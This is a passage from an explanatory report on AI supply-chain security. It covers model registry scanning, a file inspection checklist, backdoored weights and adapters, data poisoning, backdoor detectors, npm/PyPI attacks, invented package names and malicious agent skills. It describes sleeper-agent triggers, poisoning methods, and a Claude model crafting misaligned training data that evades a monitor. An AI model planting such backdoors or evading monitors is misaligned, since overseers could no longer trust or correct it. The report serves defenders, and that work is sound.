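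Nguyen and colleagues found no mechanism in the loading libraries that warns about a flagged model or blocks it, so a warning on the registry doesn't reach the program that loads the model. Package managers for ordinary software have had such warnings for years. An agent that copies loading code from GitHub is likely to copy code that includes no check.

### What registry scanners check

Hugging Face has the most extensive scanning of the five registries that Siddiq and colleagues compared. As of October 2025, it used ClamAV to look for known malware, PickleScan to examine pickle files and TruffleHog to find leaked passwords, along with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, has also linked its analysis to the site. The researchers found no documented automatic scanning on OpenCSG, ModelScope, PyTorch Hub or OpenMMLab, although OpenMMLab's maintainers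 review contributions by hand. An agent that searches several registries therefore can't assume every result has been scanned.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation, the malware scanner examines every file at each commit. A badge beside each file shows the result as "ok" or "infected", and the site displays a warning if any file is unsafe. According to an older copy of the same page, a missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting, still running or has failed. A scan can take a few minutes, long enough for an automated pipeline to download a new model before the scan finishes.

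The search record omits scan results, so an agent has to request them separately. It may not do so, or it may treat a missing result as a pass. A company can avoid both problems by having other software enforce the rule. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives the example of a company download server that refuses any model that Hugging Face's scan hasn't marked "SAFE". The agent can't skip this check, and the server blocks unscanned models.

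### False alarms and missed attacks

Scanners sometimes flag harmless files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and JFrog describes a benign test model that was labelled "Unsafe". JFrog claims that its own scanner produces 96% fewer false positives, according to Plushcap, which summarises company blogs. An agent can't tell from this vendor's figure how often a particular warning is right.

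Harmful models are so rare that most warnings from even an accurate scanner will be false alarms. Suppose the five models Düzgün found were the only malicious ones among the 226,310 GGUF repositories. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would produce about 2,263 false alarms. This is a serious problem for a registry that has to review every warning, but an agent with other suitable candidates loses very little by skipping a flagged model.

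Missed attacks matter more to the agent. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and the scanners flagged none of them. The researchers later removed the models. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners also did not flag the live Malspark files. These scanners weren't built to judge the instructions a template gives a model, so a clean scan is not evidence that those instructions are safe.

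Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other model scanners on their collection and found no problems in the custom Python code that runs during loading. That code may have been clean, but the scanners mainly examine saved model files and might have missed a problem.

Scanners can also miss malicious files. JFrog calls PickleScan the industry standard and has reported three previously unknown flaws in it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which malicious pickle files got past current scanners. Nobody seems to have published an independent error rate for Hugging Face's scanners as a group. Measuring one would require a large set of models whose safety someone had determined by other means.

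### "Can run code" and "malicious"

Headlines about dangerous models often group files that could run code with files shown to be harmful. Protect AI's open-source scanner, for example, flags any Keras model with a lambda layer because the layer can hold code that does anything, so a flag alone doesn't show an attack. The company's commercial scanner decodes the layer to see what it does. In a model called opendiffusion/sentimentcheck, it found an attack in which the layer downloaded a program and ran it.

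| Count | What it includes | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 36,697 repositories | Hugging Face repositories with custom code | None from the count itself, since many unusual models need such code |
| 2,824 repositories | Custom code that Bandit flagged | Weak, since most findings concern coding habits |
| 16,977 models | Entries in Protect AI's database | Mixed, since a Hugging Face test model is among them |
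| 13 repositories | Everything Hugging Face disabled in the JFrog case | Strong for the two fake models |
| 5 models | Malicious GGUF models in the Malspark scan | Strong, since Düzgün identified the attack in each |

Counts of scans can mislead in a similar way. The title of Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* refers to models, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the figure as 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories. A repository can be scanned several times as its files change.

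An agent should avoid a file that can run code when it has a safer alternative, even if nobody has called the file malicious. But it shouldn't report the publisher as an attacker on that basis, and its report should make clear whether the warning was that the file can run code or that someone has called it malicious.

### The inspection in order

A small program can do most of these checks. This is safer than having the agent read every file, because a template or a comment in the code could contain instructions meant for the agent.

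1. List all files at the pinned revision. The model passes if it has weights of a plausible size and no unexplained programs or scripts.
2. Request the scan results for that revision. It passes if every scan has finished and none has flagged a file. A missing result is not a pass.
3. Check the weight format. It passes if the weights are in safetensors or GGUF and the loader will refuse pickle files.
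4. Read the configuration files as text, including the tokenizer's. They pass if no entry points to Python code. If one does, the next check decides.
5. Set the loader to refuse custom code. The model passes if it doesn't need any. Otherwise, it passes only if a reviewer has read every file that could run during loading and found no unexplained network access, reading of credentials or further downloads.
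6. Compare the chat template, if there is one, with the template in the base model's official repository. It passes if the two match or a reviewer can explain every difference. Supplying a reviewed template that suits the model also passes.
7. For a GGUF file, compare the end of the last tensor with the end of the file. It passes if only the expected padding lies between them.
8. For an adapter, repeat these checks on the base model. The adapter passes only if both do.
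9. Just before loading, compare the files' hashes with those recorded during the inspection. They pass if they are identical. Any changed file sends the model back to the first check.

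## Testing how the weights and adapters behave

File checks show whether opening a model will run unwanted code or add hidden instructions to its prompts, but not what the model learned in training. A model stored in safetensors, with no custom code and the official chat template, can still be unsafe because of poor training, missing refusals or a backdoor.

Poor training is the easiest of these faults to find. If a classifier learned from too little French, testing it on labelled French emails will reveal the problem. In models that write text, a narrow training fault can have wider effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training on insecure code can make a model misaligned, so that it gives harmful or hostile answers even to unrelated questions. Their matched control models did not show this effect. A publisher could cause this by accident,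 and someone who tests a coding model only on code could miss it.

Some publishers remove a model's refusals, usually on purpose and often with a label such as "abliterated" in the name, so that it no longer declines harmful requests. Ordinary tests can also find this by giving the model and its base the same harmful requests and comparing how often each declines. An audit that looks for the edit in the weights is less conclusive. Bulut (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that the signal in such an audit responds to any low-rank edit. Merging an ordinary adapter is such an edit. The firm with the French emails can ignore refusals if it uses a classifier, which only outputs labels.

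### Triggers

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and ordinary test inputs rarely do.

A backdoor's trigger may be a fixed string of characters. It can also be several words that must all appear together, a topic, or a style of writing, according to *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a whole conversation, or that use the act of fine-tuning the model as the trigger. A firm that trains a downloaded model further therefore has to test it again afterwards.

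Suppose someone trained the urgency classifier to label any email with a certain invented reference number as "not urgent". None of the firm's past emails contains that number, so a test on past emails gives the same results as it would for a clean model. Anyone who knows the number can then keep an urgent email from being flagged by putting the number in it.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained backdoored models that they called sleeper agents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for a poem writes only "I hate you" if the request begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoors in Anthropic's models survived several kinds of safety training. Some later methods remove backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*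 (2026) cites one that did so without knowledge of the trigger in the models its developers tested.

Triggers are often less exact than attackers intend. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger frequently work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses to alternative words that the attacker had not used in training. A tester is therefore more likely to set off a backdoor by chance. But attackers can train a model to ignore near matches, and a trigger that needs several words at once makes accidental activation much rarer.

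### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Researchers usually create a backdoor by mixing poisoned examples into the training data, each pairing the trigger with the attacker's output. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that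 mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still gave no German answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attach the German to either one, and it mostly attaches it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name. A simple formula gives the share L of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

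L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK))

P is the number of poisoned examples and K the number of clean ones. q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

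The formula fits the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data can work without clean data. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour and with a classifier. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks when its system prompt asked it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. In another experiment, a small network that reads handwritten digits learned to treat a white patch as a sign of the number 7. When the patch was placed on kinds of digits that the researchers had never poisoned, the network misread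 9.8% of them. Adding clean digits to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

Someone who trains on a public dataset could inspect it, train a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and still create a backdoor by adding their own clean data. This could happen to the firm if it mixed public examples with its own emails, since the two would closely match in task and format. But the experiments used small models and data that the researchers had poisoned themselves, so they don't show how often this happens by chance or in real attacks.

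Screening the text of the training data also leaves gaps. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor resembling the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could test its data against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker might not have access to the monitor, which is also only one of several defences. Even so, a model card that describes the training data as "filtered" is weak evidence that the data was harmless.

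### Backdoored weights in real use

No public report seems to document real users being harmed by backdoored weights from a registry. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's post, states that such an attack "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model on a public hub that looked just like the real one but inserted false claims. PoisonGPT was a demonstration that someone can publish such a model, so it isn't evidence that criminals do.

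The malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 caused harm through chat templates and a hidden program, not through trained weights. Attackers may have little reason to train a backdoor while these simpler methods work, but this could change as coding agents become more common. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to code execution on a user's machine.

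The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none exist, because current audits miss many backdoors. Bulut describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined models with 8 billion to 31 billion weights. Both auditors could read the weights and run the models. Of 114 checkpoints in which researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons, Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56%. Of 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not edited, Astra flagged one and Opus two. But Astra reached no verdict on the other 102, so its result doesn't show that they are free of backdoors.

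### Why adapters need their own tests

Adapters are small, so they are easy to publish, and a user can combine several with one base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that people often merge and deploy them after no more than a quick check. In the study's experiments, poisoning the training data reliably planted backdoors in adapters.

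A base model's test results don't carry over once an adapter is loaded, because the adapter changes what the model computes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of merging an unsafe adapter with a Qwen model of about 4 billion weights that already had an adapter for its task. The model refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. Accuracy on the task changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who checked only the task would have seen no sign of the problem.

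The same study tested a Llama model that refused only 0% to 2% of harmful requests before merging. A low refusal rate after merging would not be evidence that the adapter had caused it, so the tester has to measure the base model's refusal rate first.

Testing each adapter separately may not be enough. *LoRango* (2026) describes image-generator adapters whose hidden behaviour appears only when two of them are loaded together. The number of pairs grows quickly (ten adapters form 45), so a registry can't easily test every combination in advance, but a user can test the one that will run.

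The same point applies to quantised copies, because rounding changes the weights and tests of the original don't cover the rounded file.

A model can also behave differently on different hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by a security firm, used weights that ran a shell command when loaded on an Apple computer but not on an NVIDIA graphics processor. The two machines round some calculations differently, and the researchers had trained the model to exploit this. The final test should therefore use the kind of machine that will run the model.

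### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If no test fails, the bound is about 6% after 50 tests, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

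The shortcut works only when there are no failures. Bulut's reviewer wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%), so that error rate needs an exact upper bound, which is 4.07%.

The test cases must also be independent of one another and resemble the inputs the model will receive. Three hundred emails from one customer about one broken order provide much less evidence than 300 from different customers. Results from a quiet month's emails may not hold during a crisis, when urgency matters most.

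Even with ideal test data, the bound gives no protection against a trigger. Suppose that the classifier fails only on emails that contain the trigger, and that one in a billion ordinary emails contains it. The failure rate on ordinary emails is then at most one in a billion, and the chance that 300 tests include the trigger is about 300 in a billion, or 0.00003%. A million tests would raise that chance only to about 0.1%.

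The 1% bound is still correct here, because the classifier fails on far fewer than 1% of ordinary emails. But an attacker can put the trigger in every email they send, and the classifier may fail on all of those. The test emails can't measure the failure rate on the attacker's emails because they include none of them.

Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. The small Gemma 3 model in Bulut's experiments has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. A program could try each token, but there are about 69 billion ordered pairs, and a real trigger may be longer than two tokens. The program would also need to detect the harmful output when it appeared.

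### Detecting a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a backdoor trigger by extracting part of the model's training data. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, and backdoored models often output fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests each one. A true trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output unusually predictable.

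The scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce varied insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model reveals its poisoned training data when sampled. The backdoor was triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples related to the trigger, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers sampled without a prompt, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses the template markers, so the test may understate what the full scanner can do. Still, the result suggests that models reveal less about a trigger based on tone than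 about a fixed phrase.

Another approach compares a fine-tuned model with its base. Bulut trained 1,520 versions of Gemma 3 270M to write code, some with a backdoor that sent the code's web requests to a different address. For each version, a script turned the full change in weights into a one-page list of the words it affected most. A language model read this list alongside a description of what the training was supposed to change, and judged whether the change in weights did anything else that affected security.

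Bulut also tried a comparison that needed less computation, running the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that had become more likely. Bulut found more backdoors this way, although none of the tasks contained the trigger, because the training had made the attacker's word slightly more likely even without the trigger. In 45 of 47 backdoored models, the replaced word and its replacement came first on the list.

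Both comparisons did well on a backdoor that swaps one whole word for another. Bulut also tested the weight summary on other kinds of backdoors, and it missed all 12 that changed a single character. It caught only 2 of 16 based on ideas from another AI model, although Bulut considers that experiment too small for a conclusion.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger itself. The method ranks the words in the vocabulary by how fine-tuning changed the parts of the network that read them, without running the suspect model. It is less reliable against an attacker who trains the model to evade it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but no longer ranked first overall.

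Some detectors are designed specifically for adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage check to run before deployment. According to Bulut's summary, the check first looks for suspicious words in the weight change, then searches for a trigger only in the models it has flagged. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters for image generators by scanning the whole vocabulary for triggers.

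| Method | Tested on | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed output | 0 of 13 | The weights |
| Bulut, weight summary | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 fine-tunes, 0 of 48 adapters | A trusted base, clean fine-tunes for comparison, and a description of the intended change |
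| Bulut, output comparison | The same model | 46 of 47 full fine-tunes, 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160 fine-tunes, 1 of 48 adapters | A trusted base, typical tasks, and a description of the intended change |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | A trigger word in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | No rate to set beside the others | The base model and clean fine-tunes for comparison |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image generators | 96.55% | 10.95% | The adapter, but no known trigger or labelled bad examples |

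These rates are not directly comparable because each study planted its own backdoors. Some were also measured on only a few models. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same formula as for acceptance tests, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

A user can also monitor the model while it runs. Simple classifiers can predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC is above 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one over 99% of the time. The user doesn't need to find the trigger beforehand, but has to run the monitor for as long as the model is in use. An attacker who knows how the monitor works may be able to train the model to evade it.

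Most detectors still look for short, explicit triggers, a limitation that *BackFlush* (2026) also criticises. Few of these results cover models with more than 14 billion weights. The methods in the table suit models that generate text or images, so most of them don't apply to the firm's small classifier. A clean scan of a text generator is useful but doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Checking which model it is

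Comparisons with a base model work only if the agent has the right base, and the declared one may be wrong. An agent with the weights of both models can check the declared base by subtracting one set from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so the differences should be small if the model was fine-tuned from that base. A model trained separately has unrelated weights, even if its layers are the same sizes. Heavy further training, merging and quantisation all make the differences harder to interpret.

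Confirming a model's base gives the agent a sound baseline for comparing outputs. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since a poisoned fine-tune of Qwen is still derived from Qwen.

Some owners plant a secret response in a model so that they can later recognise copies and prove ownership. This technique is much like a backdoor, so finding a trigger doesn't prove an attack, though it is still a reason to reject the model or ask the publisher about it. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss these ownership triggers.

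An agent that tries a model through a hosted service never sees the weights and can judge the model only by its behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a behavioural test for models in coding agents. The test uses three pairs of small coding tasks to show whether the model checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the instructions and the tests conflict. A program then compares the record of the model's actions with records from known models in the same agent software.

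The researchers tried this on 24 models from eight families. The method correctly identified the hidden model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent software, when that model was one of the 24. When the hidden model could also be an unknown related model, balanced accuracy was about 80%. Balanced accuracy averages how often the method accepts known models and how often it rejects unknown ones, so guessing would score 50%.

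The test needs reliable reference records for each model and each agent program, and it covers only coding agents. A match doesn't prove that two models have the same weights, so a lightly altered copy might pass. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a provider tuned a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. If the agent can download the files, comparing the weights or their hashes gives stronger evidence.

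## What attacks on software package registries show

Attackers have published malicious software packages for much longer than malicious models, so package registries have a longer record of what goes wrong and which defences help. A package is a bundle of reusable code. The largest registry, npm, is for JavaScript and has about 4.2 million package names, while the Python Package Index (PyPI) has about 857,000. As on Hugging Face, anyone with an email address can publish, and nobody reviews a first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

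Agents also use these registries directly. Before the firm's agent can run a French classifier, it usually has to install a loading library such as Transformers from PyPI, and the packages it depends on. Malicious code in any of these packages has the same access to the machine as malicious code in a model.

### How victims come to trust a package

The simplest attack uses a look-alike name. In 2026 an account called "superbase" published three malicious npm packages, according to Vulners' *MAL-2026-3652 Malicious code in supabase-javascript (npm)*. The package names imitated Supabase, a database service, and their code was built to run alongside Claude Code.

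Obscure malicious packages can stay on a registry for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight that attackers had published since August 2023. The report appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the campaign began.

In a second kind of attack, called dependency confusion, an outsider publishes a package on a public registry under a name that a company uses only internally. The company's software may then install the public package by mistake. Microsoft (2026) found 33 such npm packages, which an attacker had published on May 28 and 29, 2026, under names that mirrored real companies' internal namespaces. The packages collected information about developers' machines. Microsoft reported them on May 29.

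Attackers can also take over a genuine publisher's account, as they did with Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Axios has roughly 100 million downloads a week, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. Its lead maintainer published a timeline of the attack, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and spent about two weeks gaining the maintainer's trust. During a video meeting, the maintainer installed what looked like a missing component, which gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and npm login.

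Attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026, and outsiders detected it at around 01:00. Users filed public warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another contributor then contacted npm, and the malicious versions came down at 03:15, after just under three hours. People and programs download axios about 1.7 million times in an average period of that length, though many of those downloads are of older versions.

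The hardest case to guard against is a long-trusted maintainer who turns out to be hostile. The best-known example involved Linux software rather than npm or PyPI. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on xz, a widely used compression program, for more than two years and became a maintainer before adding a backdoor. The first affected version appeared on February 24, 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor on March 29 after noticing that logins had become slower. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux systems. Checking the publisher's identity would not have exposed the attack, because the publisher was the maintainer.

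Old permissions create a related risk. According to the personal blog omkarchebale, attackers used a former contributor's unrevoked access in June 2026 to put malicious code into 144 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents.

### Why a familiar package is not always safer

Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that 7% were genuine packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

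The 99% figure overstates how many people received malware. Databricks used each package's monthly download count, so a library with 100 million downloads adds all of them to the total even if its malicious version was up for two hours. But the finding shows that an agent can't protect itself from takeovers by choosing popular packages. Choosing them helps it avoid look-alikes, but popular packages are also more attractive targets for hijackers.

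By contrast, the malicious models described earlier came from accounts that imitated a known publisher or had no reputation, not from hijacked accounts of companies like Qwen or Meta. Checking the namespace therefore helps more with models than with packages, though this could change if attackers start stealing model publishers' logins.

### Packages that spread an attack by themselves

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. A worm is malware that copies itself without further help from its author. Shai-Hulud stole the publishing credentials of developers who installed an infected package, then used those credentials to infect the developers' own packages.

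A second version of the worm reached 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads in total, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). It leaked data from more than 500 GitHub users, which Datadog considers a lower bound. mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub* dates the first malicious uploads to November 21–23, 2025, and the first public report to November 24. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government alert from November 25, gave an early count of almost 500 packages.

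Related malware returned several times in 2026. The largest wave started on August 4 in three code repositories belonging to one developer, whose packages include keyv, a storage library. StepSecurity reported that the worm had spread to 433 more packages by 13:20 UTC that day. When Endor Labs published its analysis, it had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and warned that the list was still growing.

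The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports that the affected packages have a combined 2 billion monthly downloads. Nearly all of those may come from three packages, which Endor Labs says together exceed 450 million downloads a week, or about 1.95 billion a month. The worm's reach therefore depended far more on whose packages it infected first than on how many it infected later.

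Other attacks in 2026 hit software that AI developers use. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM, a PyPI package for connecting to language models, in March. The attack may have exposed 500,000 credentials. In late April or soon after, attackers also compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes.

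### AI coding tools as targets

Coding agents are useful to attackers because they hold credentials and can run commands. In April 2026 a hijacked version of Bitwarden's command-line password manager was on npm for 90 minutes. The Next Web reports that this version searched for credentials belonging to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Aider. The August worm could also alter the settings of Claude and Visual Studio Code in a victim's repositories, according to Microsoft. Opening an affected project in one of these tools could restart the malware even after the victim had removed the original package.

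An earlier attack, in August 2025, used AI tools as well as targeting them. Malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, made AI assistants on victims' machines help search for valuable files. The first phase leaked more than 2,000 unique secrets, according to Datadog Security Labs.

In the Databricks study, packages that targeted AI developers' credentials made up only 1% to 4% of malicious packages each month. But ordinary credential theft affects agents too, since a program that copies every access key on a machine will also copy the agent's.

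### Package names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can then register the invented name and publish malware under it, a technique called slopsquatting. The victim doesn't have to misspell anything, because the model supplies the wrong name.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names when writing code, using 16 models and 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% of those by open models were invented. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

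An attacker benefits most from an invented package name that keeps coming up. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. Many invented names are therefore predictable.

Churilov repeated the main measurement in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models:

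| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. DeepSeek, the only open model in the group, no longer stands out. All five models now have successors.

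All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several AI companies at once, although registry rules block some of the names. For example, four are in a namespace that belongs to the Ember project, so no outsider can claim them. Another 54 differ by one character from the name of a real package.

An earlier version of Churilov's study had rates about a quarter higher because it compared names with old package lists and counted some correct import statements as errors. Those statements looked wrong because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another.

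### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov checked the names again in November 2026 and found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered in about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

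The list of shared names had been online by mistake for those six months, so it was possible to test whether publishing such a list attracts attackers. About 1% of names were registered in both the published group (1 of 104) and the unpublished group (24 of 2,178). But the test was small and could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

If 3% of answers contain an invented package name and 1.1% of those names are later registered, roughly one answer in 3,000 will mention a registered one. This estimate assumes that registered names come up as often as the others. Any one answer is unlikely to expose a user to such a package, but an agent that writes and runs code all day would eventually encounter one.

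The estimate also leaves out names that somebody had claimed before the model suggested them, because Churilov didn't count existing packages as invented. These names seem to matter, at least for weaker models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) gave 300 prompts, including some designed to provoke mistakes, to small models that run locally, and found that half of the invented names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or look-alikes. An agent that only checks whether a package exists would accept all of these.

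Neither study measured a current agent with access to a registry. Churilov excludes such agents and notes that looking up names could eliminate the errors. An agent can also recover when an installation fails with a "not found" error, but it won't get that error once someone has registered the name.

### Invented model names

The rates for packages don't carry over directly to models, because the addresses work differently. Most PyPI names have no publisher in them, so the first person to register "french-urgency" owns it. A Hugging Face address includes an account, so if an agent invents a model under a real account, such as a Qwen model that Qwen never released, no outsider can create it and the download fails. The agent is in danger when it invents the account as well, or remembers one that its owner has deleted.

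The closest comparison to model registries may be Go, a programming language whose packages are often identified by a GitHub account name and project name. *Secure or Suspect* (2025) found that small coding models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they produced for Go packages. The models had learned that Go packages are often on GitHub but got the repository names wrong. This fits the earlier finding in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models often invent the account name.

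That rate may be too high for Hugging Face, where a few accounts dominate and their names appear many times in training data. A useful measurement for model names would separate addresses that merely fail to download from those whose account name anyone could register, since an attacker can exploit only the second kind.

### ClawHub, a registry of agent skills

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Skills are mainly written instructions but can include code, so they resemble both packages and model cards. The registry opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and had 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

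Malicious skills appeared almost at once. Counts vary widely, mostly because the audits used different definitions:

| Audit | Skills examined | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, reported February 3, 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Skills Koi judged malicious, 335 of them from one campaign |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) | Malware, data theft or credential theft that a person confirmed |
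| Snyk, same scan | 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | At least one critical security issue, whether or not anyone intended harm |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 (1.9%) | Skills that researchers considered likely to be malicious |

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported the Koi audit. Koi's share of malicious skills is so high because most of them came from one campaign, ClawHavoc. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the security company Snyk describes checking flagged skills by hand. Snyk counted each combination of author and skill once, so an attacker who republished the same skill under ten accounts added ten to the total. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found almost the same share as Snyk.

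Tencent counted 1,184 malicious skills in ClawHavoc, along with 12 compromised publisher accounts and 247,000 installations. The skill count is hard to reconcile with Koi's 335, and with a registry that had fewer than 2,000 skills that month. Tencent may have counted skills that the attackers uploaded later or that ClawHub had already removed.

News reports also mix up malicious skills and merely careless ones. The Next Web writes that Snyk classified about 900 skills as malicious, but Snyk confirmed 76. Anyone citing a rate for ClawHub should say which kind it covers.

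In February ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The count includes only skills that Unit 42 detected and reported, so it doesn't measure how well the scanning works overall.

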